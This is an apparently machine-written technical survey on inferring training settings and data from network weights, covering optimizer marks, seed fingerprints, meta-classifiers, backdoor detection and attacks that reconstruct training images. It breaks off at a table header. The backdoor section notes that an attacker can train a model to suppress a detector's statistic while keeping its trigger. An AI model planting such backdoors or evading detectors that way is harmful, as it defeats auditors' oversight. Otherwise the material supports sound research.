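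Beneventano and colleagues compared Muon and AdamW on a 124-million-parameter language model. The effective rank of the attention input projection was 58.0 under Muon and 22.2 under AdamW. The entropy of the spectrum, which is the logarithm of an effective rank, was higher under Muon for every type of layer at every checkpoint. The average gap was 0.38, which corresponds to a spectrum spread over about 46% more directions.

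These figures come from one run of 5,000 steps per optimizer. With η at most 0.0006 and λ = 0.01, weight decay removed no more than 3% of the starting weights. Random starting matrices have broad spectra, so some of the flatness may be left over from them. Much less of this leftover flatness would remain after a long pretraining run, and the gap between the optimizers could be larger or smaller.

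The effect also appears outside language. Stupariu and Manolache (2026), in *How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks*, trained three kinds of network to recognize 3D shapes from sets of points. They tuned the learning rate and weight decay separately for each optimizer, as a real developer would, and then trained four seeds. In the representative checkpoints they analysed, Muon gave higher stable and effective ranks in most layers of all three networks, and in every layer of one of them. The loss also curved more sharply at Muon's solutions, where the largest curvature was between 129 and 714, compared with between 12 and 33 for the Adam networks. An examiner would need suitable data to measure this curvature.

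### Where the two classes blur

How much AdamW's spectrum differs from Muon's depends on the task. In a smaller comparison, with three runs per optimizer, Beneventano and colleagues found that AdamW's stable rank collapsed when a small language model was trained on Shakespeare's text, but not when a small image transformer was trained to classify CIFAR-10 images. Muon preserved the stable rank in both. So a high stable rank would be good evidence for Muon in the language model but weak evidence in the image model. The paper, which an AI system wrote and the researchers checked, describes this result as "directional" because the two experiments differ in more than the type of data.

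Some newer optimizers fall between these classes. Muon discards the gradient's singular values S, in effect raising them to the power 0, while SGD keeps them at the power 1. *Muon^p* (Dong and Sawin, 2026) uses powers in between. With p = 1/3, singular values of 10, 1 and 0.1 become 2.15, 1 and 0.46. In training runs from scratch, the effective rank of the weights fell much further than under Muon. An examiner who had seen only Muon and AdamW networks might mistake such a network for an AdamW one.

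Developers have reasons to use these variants. Dong and Sawin found that Muon^p did worse than Muon in pretraining but better in fine-tuning. On a set of school mathematics problems, a one-billion-parameter model fine-tuned with Muon^p got 48% right with eight attempts per problem, compared with 42% for Muon and 46% for AdamW. Switching from Muon to Muon^p for the last 500 steps of pretraining also lowered the loss. A single model might therefore have been trained with three optimizers.

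The spectrum experiments show that Muon and Adam usually leave different weights in matched runs, but the researchers did not identify the optimizer of an unlabelled network in any of them. If the architecture is declared, an examiner could train small reference models with each candidate optimizer and see which the network resembles, but would have to assume that small models are a good guide to the large one. Training a classifier on many networks is the more general approach, which "Predicting training settings across thousands of trained networks" describes. The optimizer also affects how much of the training data someone can recover, as "Reconstructing training data from weights" explains.

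### Adam's outlier dimensions

Between its layers, a transformer represents each token as a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called the hidden state. Each position in the list is a channel. In most language models, a few channels hold values far larger than the rest, and they are the same channels whatever text the model reads. An examiner with the weights can therefore find these outliers by running the model on any text, without the training data.

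The usual measure is kurtosis, the average fourth power of the values' distances from their mean, divided by the square of their variance. Normally distributed values have a kurtosis of 3. If 999 channels hold values of plus or minus 1 and one holds 100, the kurtosis is about 825.

Adam is a plausible cause because it treats every coordinate separately. For a gradient of (3, 4), Adam's first step changes both weights by η, in the direction (1, 1). If the axes are rotated so that the gradient lies along one of them and becomes (5, 0), Adam moves by η along that axis, which is the direction (3, 4) in the old coordinates. The direction of Adam's step therefore depends on the choice of axes. SGD would take the same step either way. So would Muon, because rotating a matrix's rows or columns rotates Muon's step in the same way.

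In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested this on a 130-million-parameter GPT-2 model that they had already changed in two ways. They replaced the usual softmax in attention, which forces each head to distribute all of its attention, with softmax-1, which lets a head attend to nothing. They also used a normalization layer with one learned scale for the whole hidden state instead of one per channel.

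In that network, the average kurtosis was 140 under Adam and 70.5 under RMSProp, which divides by V but doesn't average the gradients. It was 5.0 under SGD with momentum and 3.2 under SGD without momentum. The SGD models trained for eight times as many steps, and the one without momentum still predicted text much worse than the Adam model, so the comparison with SGD doesn't isolate the effect of the optimizer.

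Their next experiment avoids that problem. OrthoAdam is Adam with its running averages computed in different coordinates:

1. At the start of training, the computer draws a random rotation for each block of weights and keeps it fixed.
2. At each step, it rotates the gradient and updates M and V from the rotated gradient.
3. It computes Adam's step in the rotated coordinates, rotates the step back and applies it to the weights.

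OrthoAdam gave a kurtosis of 3.0, and the model predicted text about as well as the Adam model after the same number of steps. Only the coordinates of the averages had changed, so Adam's separate treatment of each coordinate causes the outliers in this network.

That doesn't make Adam the only cause. Kaul and colleagues also repeated the experiment with more common normalization layers, keeping softmax-1 throughout:

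| Normalization | Kurtosis with Adam | Kurtosis with OrthoAdam |
|---|---|---|
| One scale for the whole hidden state | 140.0 | 3.0 |
| RMSNorm, one scale per channel | 230.4 | 380.9 |
| LayerNorm | 244.7 | 188.4 |

When each channel has its own scale, the outliers return under OrthoAdam, and in one case they are larger than under Adam. This is probably because the scales also treat the channels separately, so rotating Adam's averages isn't enough to remove the preference for particular axes. The outliers also remain under OrthoAdam when the model uses the ordinary softmax. In a Llama-style model with that softmax, the kurtosis of all tokens after the first was 170.0 under Adam and 169.5 under OrthoAdam. With softmax-1, it was 181.2 under Adam and 6.9 under OrthoAdam.

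Llama-style models normally have per-channel scales and the ordinary softmax, so large outliers in such a model are weak evidence of whether Adam or OrthoAdam trained it. Kaul and colleagues didn't train any SGD models with those standard parts. They also didn't train any models with Muon, so their kurtosis figures don't show how to tell Muon from AdamW, the distinction that matters most for current models.

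A lack of outliers is more informative. Every Adam model with the ordinary normalization in these experiments had a kurtosis above 200, so a developer who claimed to have trained a standard GPT-2 with Adam would have trouble explaining a value of 3. An examiner would still need reference models of about the right size, because kurtosis varied with size. In the main series of GPT-2 models trained with Adam, the kurtosis after the first token rose from 78 at 60 million parameters to 352 at 1.4 billion. A developer could also erase some of the evidence by rotating the hidden states, as discussed in "Which marks a deliberate evader can remove cheaply".

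An examiner who finds both a steep spectrum and large outliers may be seeing the same evidence twice. In three generations of image encoders, Chavan and colleagues measured how much of a layer's most extreme activation came from the strongest singular direction of its weight matrix. In the fifth layer, the share was 5% for CLIP, 3% for SigLIP and 93% for SigLIP2. The largest singular value rose from 3.1 to 4.9 to 10.8 across the three models.

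Chavan and colleagues attribute the trend to longer training with AdamW. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison isn't matched because the three encoders also differ in their data and training methods. When the researchers fine-tuned SigLIP2 with Muon, the large outliers mostly remained. A steep spectrum with outliers may therefore point to the pretraining optimizer even if the developer later fine-tuned with a different one.

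### The random seed

The seed fixes a network's starting weights, and Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) found in *Transformers Are Born Biased* that it also determines which tokens an untrained model tends to predict. They fed random sequences of tokens to untrained models and recorded which token each model ranked first as the next one. In a GPT-2 model with 1.2 billion parameters and seed 42, token 23062 ranked first most often, for 6.35% of sequences of 1,024 tokens. With seed 43, the most common was token 20694, at 10.2%. The vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so if each were equally likely to rank first, the most common one would typically do so for about 0.04% of 10,000 sequences.

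The preference comes from the feed-forward layers. Functions such as ReLU never return a negative number, so the outputs for two unrelated inputs overlap more than chance would suggest. Li and colleagues prove that in a simplified layer the cosine similarity of the two outputs, which is 0 for unrelated directions and 1 for identical ones, averages 1/π, or about 0.32. Further layers raise it. Attention then averages over the tokens of a sequence, which preserves what they share and cancels much of the rest. For T tokens the similarity becomes

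T / (T + π − 1)

which is 0.98 for 128 tokens. Almost any input therefore ends up pointing in nearly the same direction, which the starting weights determine, and the model favours the token whose output vector lies closest to it. In 76% of 100 untrained models, the token that best matched this direction was indeed the favourite.

The effect is stronger in some models than in others. In a small GPT-2 model with seed 42, the top token was different at each of the three sequence lengths. In a small model with the Llama-style design that many open models now use, the top token came first for only 0.06% to 0.09% of sequences, barely above chance. The bias grew with model size in GPT-2, so it might be clear in a large Llama-style model.

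An examiner needs the preferences to survive training, and Li and colleagues report that they do. Their fingerprinting method, SeedPrint, reliably distinguishes models that differ only in their starting weights, even after extensive training and on data quite unlike the training data. This is surprising because little of the starting weights survives a long run. At ηλ = 0.00002, the rate from the recipes Apte collected, weight decay leaves only 1.8% of a starting weight after 200,000 steps. If a preference lasts longer than that, training must be maintaining it, presumably because the early updates build on the directions the starting weights favoured.

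SeedPrint comes closer than the optimizer marks to identifying something about an unknown model, because an examiner who has the architecture, the initialization code and a declared seed can regenerate the starting weights. This takes very little computation, and the examiner can then compare the starting weights' preferences with the final model's. If the developer doesn't declare a seed, the examiner has to search, and each additional seed tested is another chance for a false match. If one wrong seed in a hundred matched by chance, a search through 1,000 seeds would produce about ten false matches. Small error rates therefore matter more in a search than in telling two known models apart.

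Two models may share starting weights because one descends from the other, or because two teams ran the same public code with the same random seed, such as 42. An examiner who wants to prove descent has to rule out the second explanation.

### Telling runs apart by their text

The seed can also affect the text a trained model writes. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, found that language models trained on exactly the same data could still be identified from the text they generated. They call the differences natural fingerprints. By controlling the training conditions, they found that a difference in model size, optimization settings or the random seed alone could be enough to produce them.

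This method needs only query access, but it can distinguish only between models that have already been sampled. A match shows which run produced a text, not what settings the run used. A new model trained with Muon wouldn't necessarily write like an earlier one trained with Muon.

Natural fingerprints also cast doubt on simple tests for the optimizer. Suppose a researcher trains one model with AdamW and one with Muon, and a classifier learns to tell their text apart with 95% accuracy. The classifier may have learned something about the optimizers, or it may have learned differences between the two runs that would have existed even if both had used AdamW. Differences in the weights have the same problem when there is only one run per optimizer, as with the effective ranks of 58.0 and 22.2.

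To test whether a classifier can identify the optimizer, researchers can train many networks with each optimizer, varying the seed and other settings, and test the classifier on runs left out of its training data. Its accuracy on those runs would measure how well the mark identifies an optimizer. Testing it on new text from the runs it was trained on would measure only how well it recognizes those particular runs.

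## Predicting training settings across thousands of trained networks

Researchers have also trained classifiers on many training runs to predict several settings besides the optimizer, and tested them on new runs. They call a classifier that predicts a setting from a network's final weights a meta-classifier, and a collection of networks with recorded settings a model zoo.

An examiner can use this method without a theory of how a training setting affects the weights. But the meta-classifier may rely on some peculiarity of the zoo it was trained on, and testing it on more networks from the same zoo wouldn't reveal this.

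### Sixteen thousand small image networks

*Classifying the classifier* (Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues, 2020) reports what seems to have been the first large experiment of this kind. The researchers trained 16,000 image classifiers, with between about 20,000 and 390,000 weights each, and saved every network at 20 points during training, for 320,000 snapshots in total. They chose the settings of each run at random. The first test used 3,000 of these networks, which all had the same architecture with 92,868 weights.

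They discarded the runs that had failed to learn, which left 1,758 of these networks for training and 880 for testing. They then trained a separate meta-classifier for each of six settings. Each meta-classifier was a neural network with about 11 million weights, over a hundred times as many as each network it classified.

| Setting | Options | Accuracy of a random guess | Fairly high accuracy from the weights? |
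|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN, STL-10 | 20% | Yes |
| Optimizer | Adam, RMSProp, SGD with momentum | 33% | Yes |
| Activation function | ReLU, ELU, sigmoid, tanh | 25% | Yes |
| Starting weights | constant, normal, two Glorot schemes | 25% | Yes |
| Random changes to the images | on, off | 50% | Yes |
| Batch size | 32, 64, 128, 256 | 25% | No |

Eilertsen and colleagues show the exact accuracies only in charts. Batch size may have been hard to predict because it mainly affects how noisy the gradients are. The learning rate also affects how far that noise moves the weights, and it varied 25-fold between runs, so a large batch with a high learning rate could look much like a small batch with a low one.

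The experiment left out the settings covered by the theory of weight norms. It had no meta-classifier for the learning rate. Every run used dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, and none used weight decay. The learning rate always fell by 4% after each pass over the data.

### Where the optimizer's mark was

Eilertsen and colleagues also tested a much simpler method, a linear classifier trained on 480 statistics per network. For each type of weight in each layer, they computed the mean, variance, skewness and five percentiles, both of the weights and of the differences between neighbouring weights. The linear classifier did almost as well as the deep meta-classifier, especially at predicting the dataset, the optimizer and the activation function.

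It is easy to see which numbers matter in a linear classifier. The most useful ones for predicting the dataset described the filters in the first layer, which detect edges in the images. The most useful ones for predicting the optimizer were percentiles of the biases in the convolutional layers, which are constants that neurons add to their weighted sums.

Batch normalization may explain why the biases were so informative, although the paper doesn't give this explanation. Each layer fed into batch normalization, which subtracts the average over the batch and so cancels the bias. The true gradient of the bias is therefore zero, and the computed gradient is only rounding error. Suppose that error is 0.0000001 and the learning rate is 0.001. SGD's first step moves the bias by 0.0000000001, but Adam divides by the size of the gradient, so its first step is about 0.0009. Over a whole run, the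 biases would stay almost exactly at zero, where they started, under SGD and drift away from it under Adam or RMSProp. This would fit the paper's finding that the optimizer was slightly easier to identify in networks with batch normalization than in those without it.

If this explanation is right, the mark depends on a quirk of these networks. Llama-style language models usually have no bias weights, so an examiner couldn't look for it there. But in a smaller experiment, Eilertsen and colleagues removed the bias and batch-normalization weights before running the deep meta-classifiers, and the accuracy barely changed. So the filters and weight matrices must also carry marks of the optimizer.

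They also trained meta-classifiers on only 5,000 consecutive weights, about 5% of a typical network, taken from a random position in each network and covering many architectures. These did well compared with those that used the whole network, partly because they had more runs to learn from. The starting weights were the easiest setting to recognize from a fragment, followed by the activation function and the optimizer. An examiner might therefore learn something about training from a single layer, or compare several layers that should share a training history.

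Optimizers may be harder to tell apart in practice. The learning rates for all three came from the same range, 0.0002 to 0.005. Adam and SGD move weights by very different amounts at the same learning rate, so the meta-classifiers may have relied partly on how far the weights had moved. A developer would normally choose a learning rate to suit the optimizer, which would remove some of that difference.

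### Later work, and the gap for transformers

Most later work has predicted how well a network performs, not how it was trained. Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, trained 120,000 networks of 4,970 weights each. They predicted test accuracy on small greyscale photographs from 56 simple statistics of the weights, with an R² of 0.984, where 1 would be perfect.

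Unterthiner and colleagues also warn against including networks in a zoo that differ only in their random seed. In an earlier study's data, such networks varied about a hundred times less in the quantity of interest than the networks did overall. If they end up on both sides of the split between training and test data, a predictor can score well by matching test networks to their counterparts in the training data. Unterthiner and colleagues therefore used one seed for each combination of settings. A test of an optimizer classifier needs to do the same, or at least keep all seeds of a combination on the same side of the split.

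Early methods processed all the weights at once, which limited them to tiny networks. *Towards Scalable and Versatile Weight Space Learning* (Schürholt, Mahoney and Borth, 2024) introduced SANE, which processes the weights in short pieces and can handle image networks with about 12 million weights. A model with a trillion weights is about 80,000 times larger. *Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training* (Städeli, Meynent and colleagues, 2026) used SANE and simple weight statistics to forecast the accuracy of unfinished runs, including vision transformers, so that developers could stop the weak ones early.

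*Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) introduced a zoo of small transformers that classify either handwritten digits or news articles. Each has two layers with two attention heads per layer. The zoo contains 126,552 networks, according to *Quasi-Equivariant Metanetworks* (2026). It records each network's training settings, but both papers use it to predict accuracy. *A Model Zoo on Phase Transitions in Neural Networks* (2025) suggests predicting training settings as one use for its networks.

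Even so, there seems to be no published study that predicts a transformer's optimizer, weight decay or learning-rate schedule from its final weights. For small transformers, the experiment would take few resources, since much of the data already exists. A negative result would be informative, because a method that failed on two-layer transformers would be unlikely to work on much larger ones.

### What the reference set leaves out

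A meta-classifier can only predict training settings that appear in its zoo. The 2020 zoo contains Adam, RMSProp and SGD, so if an examiner gave its optimizer classifier a network trained with Muon, the classifier would label it as one of those three. High confidence wouldn't show that the label was right, because the classifier divides all the probability among the options it has. An examiner could check whether the network lies far from everything in the zoo, but an unfamiliar architecture or dataset could also explain the distance.

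Covering the plausible ways a model could have been trained takes many runs. Three optimizers, five learning rates, five weight decay strengths, three schedules and five seeds make 1,125 combinations. Even if each run used only 1% of the computing that went into the model under inspection, together the runs would use about 11 times as much computing as that model did. Nobody can do this for a frontier model, so the runs would have to train much smaller networks.

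The marks that training settings leave may look different in larger networks, as Adam's outliers do. Unterthiner and colleagues found that a predictor trained on their tiny networks could rank much larger ones by accuracy fairly well. But a predictor can rank networks correctly even if its scores shift with network size, as long as their order stays the same. To tell whether a single model was trained with AdamW or Muon, an examiner needs the boundary between the two to stay in the same place as networks grow, or needs to know how it moves.

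The problem is milder for fine-tuning, where researchers can make many models from one base model with modest compute. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model zoo in which ten pretrained vision transformers were each fine-tuned under 24 settings. That gives 240 networks for studying fine-tuning, but only ten for studying pretraining. *Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts* (2024) predicts the categories in a model's training data from its weights, and its method also works on fine-tuned versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion.

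### Detecting backdoors from weights

Backdoors give the best evidence so far on how detection from weights alone changes with model size. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a trigger phrase appears in its input. Attackers can create a backdoor by adding poisoned examples to the fine-tuning data, so a backdoor detector in effect tests a claim about the training data.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) collects results from earlier backdoor detectors. Many of them examine adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that fine-tuning adds to a model. The detectors are usually scored by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random poisoned adapter above a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance. Several reached 1.00. But Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues needed 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model to calibrate theirs. Lelle's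 AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on those with 7 billion, and the thresholds didn't transfer. The final report of TrojAI, a US government research programme on backdoors, also concluded that weight analysis works best on smaller models with reference sets and gets much worse on large, complex ones.

These results don't necessarily apply to optimizers. A backdoor changes how a model responds to a few words, whereas the optimizer shapes every update of every matrix. Its traces in the weights could therefore fade less as models grow, but nobody seems to have measured this.

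Khilar's own method needs far fewer reference models, about five clean fine-tunes of the same base model. It works in three steps:

1. Subtract the base model's weights from the suspect's.
2. For every token in the vocabulary, measure how strongly the differences in the early layers act on that token.
3. Compare each token's score with its scores in the clean fine-tunes, and return the token that stands out most.

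The third step is essential because fine-tuning tends to amplify the same directions regardless of the data. In two unrelated clean fine-tunes, the token rankings from the second step had a correlation of 0.78. With this comparison included, the method found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors in two models of about 360 million parameters. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it picked out "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens.

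Khilar doesn't claim that the method works on models with many more than a billion parameters, and the task in the experiments was artificial. An attacker who knows the statistic can also train the model to suppress it without weakening the backdoor.

### Language models that inspect weights

In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues reported a way to read weights without a zoo of trained networks. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, they gave the raw weights of small networks to GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose language model. Given the 17,253 weights of a game-playing network and no tools, the model named the game as Breakout with 99% confidence.

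Takehi and colleagues also tested whether GPT-6 Astra could tell from a network's weights what kind of text it was trained on, an experiment Kundu (2026) describes in detail in *Same Fix, Different Weights*. They used three language models that predict text one character at a time, each with 7.2 million weights. One was trained on Python code, one on English and one on Japanese in Latin letters. They removed the layers that connect each network to particular characters, so GPT-6 Astra couldn't look up which letters were common. It named the right kind of text in both attempts on each model.

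Kundu repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 5.5 and three new models. Claude answered "English" in all 15 attempts and was right five times. It would have had a perfect score if Kundu had tested only the English model. Because Claude gave the same answer whatever the training text, that answer had a likelihood ratio of 1 and provided no evidence about which text a model was trained on.

Claude had found a useful clue by estimating how many distinct characters each model handled, about 75 to 100 for the Python model and 26 to 38 for the other two. But it took every estimate as a sign of English and never considered Japanese in Latin letters.

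GPT-6 Astra's result is harder to explain as a default guess, because the model gave three different answers, and Japanese in Latin letters isn't an obvious guess. But the result comes from only three networks with two attempts each, and the post gives no grading rules or controls. Kundu's failure doesn't refute it, because Kundu used a different inspector and different networks.

Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, tested how much a correct guess depends on prior knowledge of common datasets. Ahmed trained image classifiers with about 125,000 weights and gave the weights to Claude Opus 5.5 as text, with no tools. The table shows some of Claude's answers.

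| Training data | Test accuracy of the networks | Claude's answer | Claude's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, photos of animals and vehicles | 82% | CIFAR-10 | 90% and 92% |
| KMNIST, Japanese characters | 98% | MNIST, handwritten digits | 80% and 85% |
| Photos of fast food | 53% to 58% | CIFAR-10 | 45% to 60% |
| SAT-6, satellite images | 99.6% | CIFAR-10 animal photos | 70% |

CIFAR-10, one of the best-known datasets in machine learning, has ten classes and images of 32 × 32 pixels. All of Ahmed's networks took images of that size, and most had ten outputs, so CIFAR-10 was a natural guess even without reading the weights. When Ahmed scrambled the weights within each array, the network's accuracy fell to 8%, but Claude still guessed CIFAR-10 with 45% confidence.

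In another test, Ahmed reordered the outputs of a CIFAR-10 network so that the vehicle classes were in different positions. Claude found the group of related outputs in its new position, which it could only have done by reading the weights. But it named the classes in the standard CIFAR-10 order, so it mistook automobile and truck for deer and horse. Most of these tests were run only once, so they are better evidence of what kinds of mistakes to expect than of how often they happen.

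Claude did better when it could calculate the answer from traces that training leaves in the weights. Ahmed stopped one network after three updates, and Claude inferred from the weight file that it had trained for about three. Batch normalization keeps a running variance that starts at 1, and by default each update keeps 90% of the old value and adds 10% of the new batch's variance. After three updates the starting value still contributes 0.9³ = 0.729, and many of the running variances were close to that. After 100 updates it contributes less than 0.003%, so this method works only for networks that have barely trained.

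Claude worked out that the KMNIST networks had trained on greyscale images because the weights for the three colour channels had stayed close together. This was weak evidence, since short training on colour images can also leave the weights close together. If the channels always carry the same input, they get the same gradients, and the gap between their weights can't exceed the 0.385 that the default starting weights allow. The largest gaps in the two KMNIST networks were 0.367 and 0.345. But two of the networks trained on colour photos of fast food also stayed under the limit, at 0.383 and 0.382, probably because they had trained so little.

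None of these studies set out to test whether a language model could identify the optimizer, the weight decay or the schedule.

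## Reconstructing training data from weights

Researchers have recovered individual training images from the final weights of small classifiers. Long training pushes the weights towards satisfying an equation that contains the training images, so an attacker who has the weights can try to solve it for the images. Nobody has a usable equation of this kind for a large language model, and the methods for those models are less direct.

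### Why the weights become a sum of gradients

A two-class classifier can output a single number Φ(x) for each input x, with the classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1. The answer is correct when the sign of Φ(x) matches the label, so yΦ(x) measures how far the output is on the correct side of zero. The usual loss for one example is log(1 + e^(−yΦ(x))), which approaches zero as yΦ(x) grows but never reaches it. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, larger weights always lower the loss slightly, so the weights keep growing.

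Each example pulls on the weights with a strength of 1/(1 + e^(yΦ(x))). Suppose yΦ(x) is 5 for one example and 10 for another. The first pulls about 150 times as hard. If the weights then grow until the two values are 10 and 20, it pulls about 22,000 times as hard. Late in training, almost all of the change in the weights therefore comes from the examples that the network gets right by the smallest amount, which lie on the margin. The final weights are the sum of all the steps, so they line up with a weighted sum of the gradients at those examples:

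θ = Σ λᵢyᵢ∇Φ(xᵢ)

Here θ is the list of all the weights, and ∇Φ(xᵢ) is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights for training input xᵢ. The coefficients λᵢ are nonnegative, and zero for every example off the margin. They are unrelated to the weight decay strength λ.

Lyu and Li, and Ji and Telgarsky, proved that gradient flow leads to this equation for ReLU networks in which multiplying all the weights by a positive number c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. This requirement rules out skip connections, and bias terms beyond the first layer. The equation is one of the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions for the problem of finding the smallest weights that give every training example an output with the correct sign and a magnitude of at least 1.

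In a linear classifier, Φ(x) is the weights times the inputs, and its gradient with respect to the weights is the input. Let the training points be (2, 0) and (0, 2) in the positive class and (−3, −3) in the negative class. The smallest weights that satisfy the constraints are (0.5, 0.5), which give outputs of 1, 1 and −3. These weights equal 0.25 × (2, 0) + 0.25 × (0, 2). The third point is off the margin and contributes nothing. Moving it to (−4, −5) would leave the weights unchanged, so nobody could recover it from the weights.

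### Solving for the images

Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, turned the equation into an attack. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons on 500 small photos from CIFAR-10, to separate vehicles from animals, and a similar one on 500 handwritten digits, to separate odd from even. The attack starts from random noise and works as follows:

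1. Create 1,000 random images, half with each label, and give each a random coefficient. The attacker needs only an upper limit on the number of training images.
2. Compute the weighted sum of gradients at these images and measure its distance from the real weights.
3. Adjust the images and coefficients to shrink the distance, with a penalty for negative coefficients and for pixel values outside the valid range.

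The photo network has about 4.07 million weights, and each supplies one equation. The unknowns are the roughly 1.54 million pixel values in the 500 training images. Having more equations than unknowns suggests the solution might be unique but doesn't prove it.

After 100,000 adjustments in each of 100 runs, the attack recovered dozens of slightly noisy but easily recognizable training images. All of them were on or near the margin. For comparison, Haim and colleagues looked for training images in the first layer's weights, which have the same shape as the input, and found no more than three or four resemblances.

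The researchers identified the successful reconstructions by comparing the candidates with the real training images. An outsider without those images would be left with 100,000 candidates, many of them noise. The networks were also unusually favourable to the attack, because they were trained for a million passes over the data and their first-layer weights started very close to zero. The attack worked less well with more training images, and it didn't work on convolutional networks, the standard kind for images at the time.

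Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues (2023), in *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction*, removed some of these restrictions by using weight decay. If training minimizes the loss plus λ‖θ‖²/2 and reaches a point where the gradient of this total is zero, then

θ = −(1/λ) Σ ℓ′ᵢ∇Φ(xᵢ)

where ℓ′ᵢ is the rate at which the loss on example i changes with the network's output. This has the same form as the first equation. The earlier section on theory solved such a condition for λ with the data known. Here the data are unknown, and the attacker doesn't need λ, because the unknown coefficients absorb it.

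With weight decay, the attack worked on networks with ordinary starting weights, on a small convolutional network, and on networks trained to predict a number. For some values of λ, the strength of the weight decay, it recovered many more images than without it. Developers use weight decay for other reasons, but it can also make the training data easier to recover.

Buzaglo and colleagues counted a reconstruction as good if its structural similarity (SSIM) to a training image was at least 0.4, where identical images score 1. Out of 500 training images, they found 40 good reconstructions for a two-class network and 101 for a ten-class network, probably because more classes put more examples near a boundary. With only ten training images, a moderately wide network was enough to recover all of them. The attack still recovered some images from the largest network, which had 10,000 neurons per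 layer and was trained on 5,000 images.

Modern networks are much further from these conditions. The two obstacles to solving for λ apply here too. Scale-invariant weights are perpendicular to their gradients, so no weighted sum of gradients can equal them, and large models stop training too early. Modern networks are also trained on far more data.

### Other datasets that fit the same weights

Haim and colleagues wondered why their method found real training images at all, since nothing guaranteed that the solution was unique. Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025), in *No Prior, No Leakage*, proved that it isn't. An attacker can merge two points of the same class into one, or split one point into two, and the new dataset satisfies the equation just as well. In a ReLU network, the old and new points must activate the same neurons. In a linear classifier there is no such restriction, so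 the earlier example shows both operations:

| Positive training points | Coefficients | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) and (0, 2) | 0.25 and 0.25 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Merged: (1, 1) | 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Split: (102, −100), (−98, 100) and (0, 2) | 0.125, 0.125 and 0.25 | (0.5, 0.5) |

The merged point is the average of the two original points, weighted by their coefficients, and its coefficient is the sum of theirs. The split replaces (2, 0) with two new points, one moved by (100, −100) and the other by (−100, 100), which divide its coefficient between them. The output doesn't change along either move. Every point in the table has an output of exactly 1 and so lies on the margin, which means that knowing the size of the margin wouldn't help an attacker choose between the three datasets.

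For two-layer networks, Refael and colleagues proved that other datasets satisfying the same equation can be arbitrarily far from the real data if the training points leave some direction of the input space unused. This is common. For example, handwritten digits have corner pixels that are always black, and 500 photos can't span a space of 3,072 dimensions. An attacker could replace each digit with two copies, one with a corner pixel at +1,000 and the other at −1,000, and the equation would still hold.

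The original attack works because it uses knowledge of which pixel values are plausible. It starts from images with such values and penalizes others. Refael and colleagues tested how much the attack depends on this knowledge. They trained a network on 500 points at distance 1 from the origin and started the attack from guesses at various distances. Every run ended with about the same error in the equation, between 330 and 332, but the reconstructions were worse the further the starting distance was from 1. An attacker therefore could not use the error to tell a good run from a bad one. When the researchers shifted all the pixel values of the CIFAR-10 photos by 0.5, the attack recovered only vague features of a few images, and with a shift of 5 it failed completely. Many of its results looked like averages of several photos, as expected from merging.

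A developer could use such a shift as a defence by adding a secret constant to all the training data. Refael and colleagues don't claim this is secure, since an attacker might work out the shift from the network.

The two papers disagree about the effect of longer training. Haim and colleagues found that it improved the reconstructions. Refael and colleagues argue that a network closer to satisfying the equation exactly is harder to attack, because its points have more room to split. Both could be true, because the theorem is about which datasets fit the weights, while the earlier result is about which dataset the search finds when it starts with good prior knowledge.

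Non-uniqueness matters less when an examiner can compare reconstructions with real data. If a reconstruction closely matches a photo in a known dataset, the match is very unlikely to be accidental, even though the equation alone couldn't prove that the photo was in the training data. The examiner would still need to measure how often candidates match photos that the network never saw, particularly with a threshold as loose as 0.4 and 100,000 candidates to choose from.

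### How the optimizer affects what leaks

The equation above applies to SGD. Other optimizers also favour large margins, but relative to different measures of weight size. Under suitable assumptions and for a given margin, Muon keeps the largest singular value of each matrix small, and Adam keeps the largest single weight small. *Which Optimizer Leaks Most?* (Habani, Refael and Lindenbaum, 2026) derives the corresponding condition for each and uses it to build an attack.

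Suppose the weights are (3, −3, 1). The SGD condition requires the weighted sum of gradients at the training points to be a multiple of (3, −3, 1). The Adam condition requires only that the sum be zero wherever the weight isn't the largest in absolute value, and that it match the sign of the weight elsewhere. The sums (1, −1, 0) and (5, −0.1, 0) both satisfy the Adam condition. That condition would be the same if the weights were (3, −3, 2) or (7, −7, 0.5), because it depends only on which weights are largest in absolute value and on their signs. Many different datasets can therefore satisfy it.

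Muon's condition depends on the directions that go with the largest singular value of each matrix. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix with a single largest singular value, 1,998 independent numbers describe these directions, compared with 999,999 for the SGD condition and none for the Adam condition. Muon also tends to even out singular values (see the section on matched runs), so several can tie for the largest, and the attack has to allow for this.

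Habani and colleagues tested the attacks on networks like those in the 2022 experiment and averaged the SSIM of the 30 best reconstructions. On two-class CIFAR-10 with 500 images, when the attack had no knowledge of valid pixel values, the averages were 0.551 for networks trained with Muon, 0.229 for SGD and 0.138 for Adam. On the odd-or-even digits they were 0.431, 0.346 and 0.249.

By the count of independent numbers, SGD should leak more than Muon. The likely reason it doesn't is speed. The equations hold only after very long training, and the Muon networks reached a loss of about 0.0000001 within 10,000 steps, while SGD needed a million. To test this, Habani and colleagues retrained all the networks to a loss below 0.00000001 and gave the attack the valid pixel range:

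| Training images | SGD | Adam | Muon |
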